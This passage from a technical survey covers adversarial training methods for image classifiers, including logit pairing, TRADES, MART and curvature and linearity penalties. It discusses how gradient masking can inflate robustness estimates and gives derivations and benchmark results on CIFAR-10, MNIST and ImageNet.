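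Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, show that the penalty always favours smaller logits unless the paired logits already agree. If a common factor γ multiplies all the logits, the penalty is proportional to γ², so gradient descent on the penalty pushes γ towards zero. The classification loss opposes this shrinking, which in the example raises the loss on the clean image from about 0.00005 to 0.31.

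Clean logit pairing applies this pressure even more directly. For two images drawn independently, the expected squared difference between their logits is twice the total variance of the logits across the data. The penalty is therefore zero only when the network gives every image the same logits.

A formula from Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, shows why shrinking alone does not help. If the logits change linearly near x, the smallest ℓ∞ change that moves the image from its true class y to class j is about

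(z_y − z_j) / ‖ ∇z_y − ∇z_j ‖₁

Shrinking the logits lowers both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, as it does for the safe radius in the margin theorem. Shafahi and colleagues found in their measurements that adversarial training reduced both, but it reduced the gradients in the denominator much more.

Uniform shrinking does not stop PGD from finding adversarial examples either. In a two-class network it leaves the sign of the gradient unchanged, so PGD takes the same steps as before. The high accuracy under short attacks must therefore have another cause, which the plots of the loss suggest.

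ALP compares the logits at only two points, the image x and the point where a short attack ends. If training creates small bumps in the loss around x, a ten-step attack may climb the nearest bump and stop where the logits are still close to those of x. Both the pairing penalty and the classification loss are then low, even if an adversarial example lies beyond the bump. This account fits the dips and bumps that Engstrom and colleagues saw, but their plots cannot prove that training produced them this way.

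The variants that need less computation control the logits only at the training images and noisy versions of them. Shafahi and colleagues found that without noise, neither logit squeezing nor label smoothing, which trains towards less confident targets, gave any robustness to PGD on MNIST. They suggest that noise extends the flattened region around each image, and that larger noise protects better against attacks that move further from the image. An attacker can still search for a perturbation that leaves that region.

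Mosbach and colleagues found many local maxima in the loss around images under both variants that need less computation. They also recorded the final loss of 10,000 PGD runs on individual MNIST images. With ten classes, a loss above −log(0.1), about 2.30, guarantees a wrong prediction, because the true class has a probability below 0.1 and some other class must have a higher one. For some images, few of the starting points led to a loss this high. However, a distorted loss surface does not prove masking. The MNIST network trained with ALP on clean class labels had a local maximum at the image itself, yet it kept 88.9% accuracy against all 10,000 starts.

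### Pairing as logit regularization

Summers and Dinneen asked how much of ALP's benefit came from keeping the logits small. Expanding the penalty separates the two effects:

‖ z(x) − z(x̃) ‖² = ‖ z(x) ‖² + ‖ z(x̃) ‖² − 2 · z(x)ᵀz(x̃)

The first two terms are logit squeezing, applied to the clean and the altered image. Only the last term rewards agreement between them.

On CIFAR-10, adding ALP to adversarial training reduced the variance of the logits on clean test images from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding logit squeezing instead of ALP recovered slightly more than half of ALP's gain under a ten-step attack. Squeezing the logits of a network already trained with ALP reduced its robustness. Much of ALP's apparent benefit therefore came from smaller logits.

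Summers and Dinneen then replaced the squared difference with a cross-entropy term for agreement and a separate, adjustable penalty on the size of the logits. They combined this with label smoothing and training on blends of two images, and called the result LRM. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with ε = 0.03. SPSA is an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs instead of computing it directly.

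| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing only | 86.9% | 34.4% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Plain adversarial training | 75.8% | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| ALP | 74.0% | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| LRM | 68.5% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

ALP's robustness did not collapse here as it had on ImageNet. But its lead over plain adversarial training was 3.1 points under 1,000-step PGD and only 0.7 under SPSA, on a sample of 1,000 images. Summers and Dinneen infer that ALP and LRM probably mask gradients to some extent, which even 1,000 steps of PGD do not reveal, though they consider part of the gain real. Label smoothing masked gradients far more. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately reproduced this masking by combining label smoothing with single-step adversarial training.

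Shafahi and colleagues were more optimistic about the less computationally demanding methods. With strong logit squeezing and noise, a large CIFAR-10 network had 90.49% clean accuracy and 49.73% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with ε = 8/255, compared with 87.25% and 46.90% for adversarial training. With 1,000 steps, its robust accuracy fell to 40.94%, and they acknowledged that the adversarially trained network was stronger under such attacks. They argued against gradient masking partly because an attack with no limit on perturbation size reduced accuracy to zero, but a network can pass that check and still mask gradients. They also increased the number of steps and the number of random starts separately, whereas Mosbach and colleagues had needed to increase both together.

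The original ImageNet comparison also understated adversarial training. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes a larger network trained without pairing, on adversarial images alone. Under targeted attacks with the same radius of 16/255, it kept 52.5% accuracy after ten steps and 39.2% after 2,000. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) then compared the methods in one set-up, with a 30-step attack in training and a 2,000-step attack in testing. Mixed adversarial training, which uses both clean and adversarial images, reached 20.9% accuracy. Adding ALP raised this to 23.0%, and removing the clean images instead raised it to 39.2%.

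Xie and Yuille traced the weakness of mixed training to batch normalization, a layer that rescales a network's internal values using averages over the batch. Clean and adversarial images have different averages, so mixing them makes the rescaling less accurate. When the two kinds of image were normalized separately, mixed training reached 38.3% without ALP and 35.3% with it. The same problem may explain why pairing helped Mosbach's networks mainly when half of their training images were clean.

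### Changes in evaluation practice

Kannan and colleagues had used what was then the standard attack, so the lesson was mostly about its settings. Mosbach and colleagues recommended a grid search over step size and number of steps, together with many random starts. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, cites Engstrom's result as a reason for care with short attacks. It advises testers to plot the attack's success against the number of steps and to check that doubling the steps does not help. Among its other recommendations are to:

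- try at least one attack that uses no gradients;
- avoid relying only on the attack used in training;
- report all the attack's settings;
- release the same model that the paper evaluates.

The last point would have avoided the uncertainty over which ALP models Engstrom's group had refuted.

An evaluation can overestimate robustness even when its attack takes many steps. On MNIST, 200 large steps from a single start left clean logit pairing with 29.1% accuracy, and only using 10,000 starts reduced this to 4.1%. The choice of gradient-free attack matters too, since SPSA left the same network at 44.8%. *Square Attack* (2019) reports that a single run of its random search, with up to 20,000 queries per image, reduced clean logit pairing to 6.1% and logit squeezing to 2.6%. This search is the gradient-free part of AutoAttack. Croce and Hein, who designed AutoAttack, cite Mosbach's results as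 evidence that PGD depends heavily on its step size.

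## TRADES: trading clean accuracy for stable predictions

TRADES (TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization) adds to the ordinary classification loss a penalty for the largest change in predictions that an attacker can cause within the perturbation radius. The penalty is nearly the same as VAT's, but Zhang and colleagues derived it from a bound on the error under attack. Kannan's group had offered only an intuition for logit pairing, which has held up much worse than TRADES against strong attacks. Some TRADES training runs still fail in a way that PGD does not reveal.

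### Natural error and boundary error

The derivation starts with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The network computes a single score s(x) and predicts the score's sign. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three error rates:

- The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the network misclassifies.
- The robust error is the share of inputs for which the network misclassifies at least one point within distance ε, counting the input itself.
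- The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where the prediction changes.

An attacker can succeed either because the network is already wrong at x or because it is right at x and wrong somewhere nearby. These cases cannot overlap, so

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Zhai's group used a similar split for unlabelled data, but theirs is only an upper bound because it also counts changed predictions on inputs the network already misclassifies.

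Reducing one of the two errors can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues show this with an example in which a number x is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They divide the range into intervals of length ε whose classes alternate between −1 and +1. With ε = 0.1 there are ten intervals, and x = 0.23 lies in the third, which has class −1.

The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible natural error, predicts the correct class in every interval, so its natural error is 0. But every point lies within ε of a neighbouring interval, so an attacker can always change the prediction, for example by moving an input from 0.23 to 0.31. Its boundary error and robust error are therefore both 1. A classifier that always predicts +1 is wrong on half of the inputs, but no attacker can change its prediction. Its natural error is 1/2, its boundary error is 0 and its robust error is 1/2.

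No classifier can have a robust error below 1/2 here. Each x in a negative interval has a partner x + ε in the next, positive interval, and an attacker can move either point to the other. A classifier that is safe at x must also predict −1 at x + ε, which is wrong there, so at most one point of each pair can be safe.

The conflict arises because the classes touch. Moving 0.23 to 0.31 puts the input in the other class, so a classifier is right to change its answer. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* proved that accuracy and robustness are compatible when the classes lie far enough apart. The interval example therefore shows that a trade-off can be unavoidable for some data, but not that it is unavoidable for photographs of cats and dogs.

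### The surrogate bound

Gradient descent cannot minimise these error rates directly. They count mistakes, so a tiny change to the weights usually leaves them unchanged and the gradient is zero. The usual solution is a surrogate loss φ, a smoother function that is large for wrong answers and small for right ones. Its argument, a = s(x)·y, is positive when the prediction is correct. Common choices are the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − a), and the logistic loss, log₂(1 + exp(−a)).

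Zhang and colleagues require the surrogate loss φ to be non-negative, at least 1 at zero and "classification-calibrated". The last condition means that wherever one class is more likely than the other, a score with the wrong sign has a higher expected loss than the best possible score. Without it, minimising the surrogate might not produce the Bayes classifier.

The bound has one term for each kind of error. For the natural error, they use an older theorem. Let R* be the lowest natural error that any classifier can reach and φ* the lowest average surrogate loss. The theorem states that

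natural error − R* ≤ ψ⁻¹( E[φ(s(x)·y)] − φ* )

where ψ is an increasing function that depends on the surrogate. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so the excess error is at most the excess loss.

The boundary error is at most the average, over inputs x, of the largest value of φ(β · s(x) · s(x′)) for x′ in the ε-ball around x. If the decision boundary passes within ε of x, some x′ in the ball has a score of zero or of the opposite sign to s(x), so s(x) · s(x′) ≤ 0. Multiplying by a positive β keeps the product at or below zero, where the usual surrogates φ are at least 1. The largest value in the ball is therefore at least 1 for every input that counts towards the boundary error, and it is never negative for the others.

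Adding the two terms gives

robust error − R* ≤ ψ⁻¹( E[φ(s(x)·y)] − φ* ) + E[ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ(β · s(x) · s(x′)) ]

Only the first term uses the correct label. The second is a consistency penalty.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight in the worst case. For any gap between 0 and 1 and any positive tolerance, they can construct a data distribution, a score function and a β for which the left side equals that gap and the bound is tight to within that tolerance. The proof requires φ to approach zero for very confident correct answers, as the usual surrogates do. Therefore, no uniformly smaller bound of this form can hold for all data and all classifiers, though the bound may still be loose for a particular network.

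The TRADES paper measured the gap between its upper bound and the robust error on a simple task, telling apart the MNIST digits 1 and 3 with the hinge loss and ε = 0.1. The gap was less than 0.007 for all four values of β tested. The robust error was itself only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice as large. That is close enough for the bound to be useful as a training objective, but it is weak evidence about harder tasks, where neither quantity is near zero.

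### From two classes to many

The theory covers only two classes. For more, Zhang and colleagues replace φ with cross-entropy, compare the network's full lists of class probabilities, and move β outside the penalty. They also drop ψ⁻¹ and rely on β to make up for it. They describe the multi-class version as a heuristic. In the form that later papers use, it minimises

cross-entropy( f(x), y ) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

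In the original paper, the penalty is a cross-entropy between the two outputs. This equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of f(x), a measure of how spread out the clean prediction is. The entropy does not depend on x′, so both forms have the same worst-case neighbour. Their weight updates differ slightly because the cross-entropy form also discourages uncertain predictions on clean images.

Suppose a two-class network gives an image probabilities of 0.8 for the correct class and 0.2 for the other, and an attack changes these to 0.4 and 0.6. The classification loss on the clean image is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. The KL divergence between the clean and attacked predictions is 0.8 · log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.6), or about 0.33. With β = 6, the penalty contributes 2.01 to a total loss of 2.23, or about 90%. Plain adversarial training would use only the attacked image, with a loss of −log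 0.4, or about 0.92.

TRADES searches for the x′ that maximises its own penalty, as the bound requires, whereas logit pairing attacks the correct label.

### The training algorithm

Training needs a learning rate, a batch size, a number of attack steps K and an attack step size α. Each update then runs as follows:

1. Read a batch of images x with their labels y.
2. For each image, set x′ = x + 0.001 · n, where n is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 for every pixel value.
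3. Repeat K times: x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇D( f(x), f(x′) )) ), where D is the discrepancy, the gradient is with respect to x′, and Π returns x′ to the ball of radius ε.
4. Compute loss(f(x), y) + β · D( f(x), f(x′) ), average it over the batch, and move the weights one step against its gradient.

The noise in step 2 is necessary because the penalty's gradient is zero at x. The noise has a standard deviation of about a quarter of a brightness step (1/255 of the pixel range), so it hardly alters the image. PGD usually starts at a random point in the ball instead.

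For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used ten attack steps of 0.007 within a radius of 0.031. The steps add up to more than twice the radius, so the search could recover from a poor first direction. Zhang and colleagues note that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

VAT holds f(x) fixed, but the weight update in step 4 of TRADES changes both f(x) and f(x′). This risks training the model to give every image the same prediction. The risk is lower than it was for Uesato's unlabelled images because TRADES normally trains on labelled images, where the classification loss penalises identical predictions for every image.

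### What the experiments measured

The original experiments show how β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 and a small network on MNIST. They attacked the CIFAR-10 network with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031 and the MNIST network with 40 steps at ε = 0.1.

| β | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
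|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 99.35% | 93.21% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

As β increased on CIFAR-10, each extra point of robust accuracy came with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 6 more points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range, probably because the task is easier.

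A larger network, WRN-34-10, trained with TRADES at β = 6 reached 56.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for plain adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.92% compared with 87.30%. With β = 1, TRADES had higher accuracy than plain adversarial training on both measures, at 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust. TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions and let attackers see only the predicted labels. On average, attacks needed perturbations 11.41% larger to fool it than to fool the runner-up.

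These figures did not depend on a short attack, unlike the ImageNet result for logit pairing. With 1,000 steps of PGD instead of 20, the robust accuracy of the β = 6 network fell only from 56.61% to 56.43%. Croce and Hein later reported that AutoAttack reduced it to 53.08% and the plain network's to 44.04%, which shrank the lead of TRADES by about half a point. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left the TRADES network at 59.43% when used alone. It was therefore weaker than the gradient-based attacks, as is normal for a network without gradient masking.

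The order was different on MNIST, where Square Attack was the strongest of the four. It reduced the TRADES network's accuracy to 92.97%, while the gradient attacks left it at 93.58% or more. The difference is small, but it suggests that gradients were slightly less reliable for finding adversarial examples on that network.

### The effect of stopping early

Much of TRADES's lead over plain adversarial training came from a difference in when training stopped. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while robust accuracy on training images keeps improving. They call this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the robust test accuracy of plain adversarial training peaked at 56.8% and ended at 48.6%.

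The published TRADES figure came from an early checkpoint, a copy of the network saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues repeated the TRADES experiment, robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and fell to 49.4% by the end. With early stopping, plain training did about as well as TRADES, and the two methods were also close at the end of training.

AutoAttack gave a similar result. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, a plain adversarially trained network from Rice's group had 53.42% robust accuracy, and TRADES had 53.08%. Some of the networks' settings differed, so this small gap doesn't show that either method is better.

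TRADES keeps some advantage in other comparisons. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, trained WRN-34-10 with each method and compared the best checkpoints. TRADES led by 3.7 points under 20-step PGD, with 56.40% accuracy against 52.68%. It led by only 1.3 points under CW, an attack that maximises the difference between the highest wrong logit and the correct one.

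TRADES may also lose less robustness late in training. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) counted the test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly under attack at its best checkpoint but not at its last. These images made up 7.32% of the test set for TRADES and 10.21% for plain adversarial training. The networks still classified the unperturbed images correctly, but smaller perturbations were enough for an attack to succeed.

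How well TRADES works also depends on the network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which compared ways of adapting pre-trained networks, found that TRADES did better than plain adversarial training overall. The advantage was largest for convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns, and for hybrids of convolutional and attention-based networks. The two methods were about equal on purely attention-based networks. Existing implementations of TRADES also keep the computations for both the clean and the altered image in memory, which is a disadvantage for large networks.

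### MART: more weight on misclassified examples

TRADES applies the same β to every training image, including those that the network gets wrong before any attack. Wang and colleagues tested whether these images should be treated differently. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, separated the 13% of training images that it misclassified, and picked an equally large set that it classified correctly. They then retrained the network, leaving one set or the other unaltered while attacking all the remaining images. Robustness fell drastically when they left the misclassified images unaltered, but hardly changed when they left the correctly classified ones unaltered. For the misclassified images, the choice of loss mattered more than the strength of the attack. A weak one-step attack on them worked almost as well as a ten-step attack, whereas adding a KL penalty for them improved robustness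 substantially.

Their method, MART (Misclassification Aware adveRsarial Training), builds this finding into the objective:

BCE( f(x′), y ) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) · (1 − p_y(x))

Here p_y(x) is the probability that the network gives the correct class on the clean image. The penalty has a tenth of its full weight when p_y(x) is 0.9 and four fifths when it is 0.2. The factor changes smoothly during training, so MART needs no fixed division into correctly and incorrectly classified examples. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, is the usual cross-entropy on the attacked image plus −log(1 − q), where q is the highest probability of any wrong class. The extra term widens the margin between the correct class and its closest rival. MART finds x′ by attacking the correct label, as plain adversarial training does. Wang and colleagues saw no benefit from maximising the KL divergence instead.

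With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, MART reached 55.57% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 54.87% under CW, compared with 50.25% and 48.29% for TRADES, at almost the same clean accuracy. On the larger WRN-34-10, MART's lead at the best checkpoint was 2.2 points under PGD and 2.6 under CW. Removing either the KL penalty or its weighting reduced robustness, so the gain did not come from BCE alone. Wang and colleagues also found that the SPSA attack was no stronger than PGD, and took this as evidence against gradient masking. This is weak evidence, because SPSA had also failed to expose the weakness of clean logit pairing.

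An AI agent running Qwen 3.6 Plus later extended this idea in *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems try to improve machine-learning methods. Its variant of TRADES sets the weight by the network's confidence on the attacked image instead of the clean one, and applies that weight to both the KL penalty and an added cross-entropy loss on the attacked image. The variant helped on harder tasks with many classes but made training on MNIST unstable.

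### Runs that overestimate their robustness

The AutoAttack score of the released TRADES network may not hold for other runs of the same code, which can behave very differently with a different random seed for the initial weights and the order of the images. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li et al., 2024) reports that some runs have high accuracy under PGD but far lower accuracy under AutoAttack. With one CIFAR-100 configuration, an unstable seed scored 28.72% under PGD but only 10.42% under AutoAttack, a relative drop of nearly two thirds. The network that Zhang's group released lost only about 6% of its published figure under AutoAttack.

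Because the failure happens by chance, Li and colleagues trained each configuration ten times and counted the failed runs. Failures became more likely with a lower β, smaller batches or a higher learning rate. They were also more likely on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10. The effect of β is inconvenient for developers who want to keep clean accuracy high, because they would naturally choose a low β.

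Early stopping can make this problem worse. It keeps the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. Developers usually measure that accuracy with PGD because running AutoAttack after every pass through the data would take too long. A failed run has an inflated PGD score, so early stopping can select it over a sound one.

#### The proposed cause

Li and colleagues attribute the failures to gradient masking. One sign of it is the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which measures how far an attack is from having finished its search. If g is the gradient of the attacked loss at x′, then

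FOSC = ε · ‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x)ᵀg

The FOSC uses the gradient to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the ball. For an image of two pixels with ε = 0.03 and g = (2, −1), the best perturbation is (0.03, −0.03), and an attack that has reached it has a FOSC of 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. If the attack has stopped at (0.03, 0.03), the FOSC is 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06, because changing the second pixel's perturbation to −0.03 should still raise the loss.

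In a well-behaved run, ten steps bring the attack close to a point where the gradient no longer leads to a better perturbation, and the first-order stationary condition (FOSC) stays low. A high FOSC means that the attack stopped short of such a point. This happens when the loss surface bends so sharply that the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the gradient at the next. The network then trains on weak adversarial examples, and its penalty is low even though stronger ones remain.

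The way TRADES searches for x′ appears to contribute to the failures. They disappeared when Li and colleagues replaced the search on the KL divergence with one that attacks the correct label. The KL search looks for any large change in the output, starts almost exactly at x and never uses the label. The network may therefore learn to make this search miss one particular kind of perturbation. This fits with the test on MART, where the KL search brought no gain in robustness over the label-based one. If both searches are equally good on average, the label-based one is the safer choice, though it no longer maximises the penalty in the bound.

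#### Recovery and remedies

Some unstable runs recovered without intervention, which Li and colleagues call self-healing. After a period of overestimated robustness, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack closes and training continues normally. Training can therefore leave the masked state, and Li and colleagues looked for a way to push the network out of it deliberately.

To remedy this, Li and colleagues monitor the FOSC during training and add Gaussian noise to the input images whenever it exceeds a threshold. The noise moves the points at which the network computes its loss, so distortions that fit the exact training images no longer lower the penalty reliably. Runs without such distortions stay below the threshold and train as usual. Li and colleagues also suggest safer settings, such as a larger β or larger batches, or retraining with another seed when the two attacks disagree.

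Adversarial weight perturbation did not solve the masking problem. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced it as an addition to TRADES, MART and similar methods. Before each update, it shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that most increases the adversarial loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours solutions whose loss changes little when the weights change, and it narrows the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. Masking may have persisted because it concerns how the loss changes with the pixels rather than the weights.

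*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) trained networks on images with completely random labels. Plain adversarial training failed to converge because its gradients were unstable, while TRADES converged and fitted the labels. This does not rule out gradient masking in TRADES, because the experiment tested whether the weights settle, and they can settle in a masked network too. The training loss can fall smoothly even when the attack inside the training loop has stopped working.

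### Work since the instability study

There has been little follow-up on the finding. *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature survey with an automated testing tool, restates it and says that understanding of gradient masking is still evolving, with no single procedure yet able to detect masking in every kind of system researchers now test. It does not report that anyone has repeated the ten-run experiments.

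A related failure is better documented in adversarial training with single-step attacks, which takes less compute. This training can suffer "catastrophic overfitting", in which accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero within a few passes through the data, while accuracy under the one-step training attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trace this partly to the fixed size of the perturbation. They tested a failed network, trained at ε = 8/255, with one-step attacks of many sizes. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, so the network had learned to resist only perturbations of certain sizes.

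The remedy proposed by Teymourian and colleagues varies the step size at random and adapts its upper limit to the curvature of the loss. They also propose using the angle between the gradients at the start and end of the attack as a warning sign. In one run, this angle began to change about 50 batches before the accuracies under one-step and multi-step attacks separated. The KL divergence that TRADES penalises changed later than the angle did. They studied single-step training, so their explanation may not carry over to the ten-step search in TRADES. Still, both their remedy and the noise used by Li's group work by making it less predictable which points the network trains on.

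Researchers also continue to change how TRADES finds its neighbours. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (November 2026) starts from the TRADES objective but generates x′ by maximising the sum of the cross-entropy on the correct label and the KL divergence from the clean output. The cross-entropy term pushes the attack towards a wrong answer, and the KL term makes it disturb the whole list of probabilities. Bringing the label back into the search also removed the failures in Li's experiments, but this paper does it to make the training attacks stronger.

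## Penalties that ask for local linearity

VAT and TRADES penalise every change in the output near x. Other penalties target only the part of the change that a linear approximation at x fails to predict. If the loss is nearly linear across the ball, its gradient at x shows how far an attacker can raise it, and a one-step attack finds almost the worst perturbation. Much of the appeal is that training could then use fewer attack steps, and so less compute. Below, ℓ(x) means loss(f(x), y) with the correct label y held fixed.

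### Input-gradient penalties

The simplest way to flatten the loss is to penalise its slope at x. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) penalised the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The resulting networks resisted adversarial examples made to fool other networks. But an attacker with access to the weights can attack the network directly, and in the CIFAR-10 comparison by Zhang and colleagues this defence had 0% robust accuracy under PGD.

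One weakness, which Helland and VanHoudnos note, is that Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised the gradient's Euclidean length instead of the sum of its entries' absolute values, which is what matters against an ℓ∞ attacker. A network can also shrink the gradient just by becoming very confident.

A more basic problem is that the gradient gives the slope only at x, and the loss can bend upwards a short distance away. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, quantify this for a loss that is quadratic near x. Let G be the Euclidean length of the gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to the pixels, and c the rise in loss needed to change the prediction. A perturbation of length r raises the loss by at most G·r + ½ν·r². Setting this equal to c and solving for r shows that an attacker must move at least

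(G/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/G²) − 1 )

Suppose a two-class network has a loss of 0.1 at x. Its prediction changes when the loss passes log 2, about 0.693, so c, the increase needed to change the prediction, is 0.593. With a gradient of G = 1 and a curvature of ν = 100, the safe distance is 0.099. Cutting the gradient to a tenth raises the distance only to 0.108, while cutting the curvature to a tenth raises it to 0.259.

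The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the cosine between these two directions on CIFAR-10. It averaged 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples, compared with an expected value of about 0.02 for two random directions.

### The local linearity regularizer

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the departure from a straight line over the whole ball:

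γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x) |

They first tracked γ during plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With one or two PGD steps per update, γ was around 10 and the final network had no robustness. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%.

The link between γ and robustness takes two lines to prove. For any δ in the ball, adding and subtracting the gradient term gives

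ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = δᵀ∇ℓ(x) + [ ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x) ]

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and the bracket is at most γ in absolute value by definition. Therefore

| ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) | ≤ | δᵀ∇ℓ(x) | + γ(ε, x)

If the loss at x is 0.1, the gradient term never exceeds 0.2 and γ is 0.1, the loss is at most 0.4 throughout the ball. The correct class therefore has a probability of at least exp(−0.4), or about 0.67, so the prediction cannot change.

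The local linearity regularizer (LLR) penalises both terms. Training minimises the average of

ℓ(x) + β · γ(ε, x) + μ · | δ*ᵀ∇ℓ(x) |

where δ* is the perturbation with the largest departure from the line, and μ is a second weight. Qin and colleagues search for δ* with a few steps of PGD. The bound needs the true maximum of γ and the gradient term for every δ, so a low training loss does not certify the network.

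The evaluation used stronger attacks than most papers of the time did. Each attack maximised a difference between logits for 200 steps from 20 random starts. The "multi-targeted" version also targeted every wrong class in turn. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 8/255 for networks that Qin and colleagues trained themselves, all with the WRN-40-8 architecture.

| Training | Clean | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
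|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

LLR led only under the stronger attack. Its lead over TRADES also depends on which TRADES network is used for comparison. The network that Zhang's group released, which has a different architecture, kept 52.58% accuracy under the same multi-targeted attack. On CIFAR-10, LLR therefore roughly matched the best existing defence, but it used 15 search steps per update, so it didn't save much computation there either.

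The gains were larger on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. LLR reached 72.7% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy on 1,000 test images, compared with 69.2% and 39.7% for adversarial training. It used 2 search steps instead of 30, which cut training time on 128 Google TPU cores from 36 hours to 7. At ε = 16/255, the radius used in the disputed logit-pairing results, LLR's clean accuracy fell to 51.2% and its robust accuracy was 6.1%, no better than the other methods'. Qin and colleagues argue that perturbations of this size visibly change the image, enough to erase objects.

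When CIFAR-10 networks were trained with a two-step search, LLR had 44.5% robust accuracy under the multi-targeted attack, while adversarial training had 0%. With a one-step search, LLR had only 1.6%. A linearity penalty can work with a weaker search than adversarial training needs, but it still depends on the search finding the places where the loss is nonlinear.

### Curvature regularization

Curvature regularization (CURE), the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, came slightly earlier and avoids the search. A straight line has the same gradient everywhere, so CURE compares the gradient at x with the gradient a short distance h away:

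‖ ∇ℓ(x + h·z) − ∇ℓ(x) ‖²

Dividing the gradient difference by h would give a finite-difference estimate of Hz, the product of the Hessian H and the direction z, much as in VAT's power iteration. CURE skips the division and absorbs the constant into the penalty weight. Averaged over random directions z, ‖Hz‖² equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, so a penalty using random z would reduce curvature in all directions. But only a few eigenvalues are large, and the gradient tends to point along their eigenvectors. CURE therefore sets z to the sign of the gradient, rescaled to length 1.

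The distance h has to be large enough to matter to an attacker. Many networks use ReLU units, which make the logits piecewise linear in the pixels. The logits' exact second derivatives are then zero at almost every point, even if the slope changes abruptly nearby.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used CURE to fine-tune ordinary CIFAR-10 networks for 20 epochs. The penalty takes two backward passes, compared with around ten for a strong training attack. Under 20-step PGD with ε = 8/255, CURE raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A wider network reached 41.4%, against 45.8%. The wider network's accuracy was 41.1% under 100-step PGD and 44.5% under the gradient-free SPSA attack, so there was little sign of gradient masking. These results support the claim that reducing curvature produces robustness, though less than adversarial training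 does.

### Losses that are straight but steep

A locally linear loss can still rise steeply enough for an attacker to change the prediction. For example, a two-class network with score s has the loss ℓ = log(1 + exp(−s)), and an attacker can move the score by up to 0.4. The network classifies an image with s = 0.2 correctly, with a probability of 0.55. Moving the score to −0.2 changes the prediction and raises the loss from 0.598 to 0.798. The tangent at s = 0.2 predicts a loss of 0.778, so γ is only 0.02.

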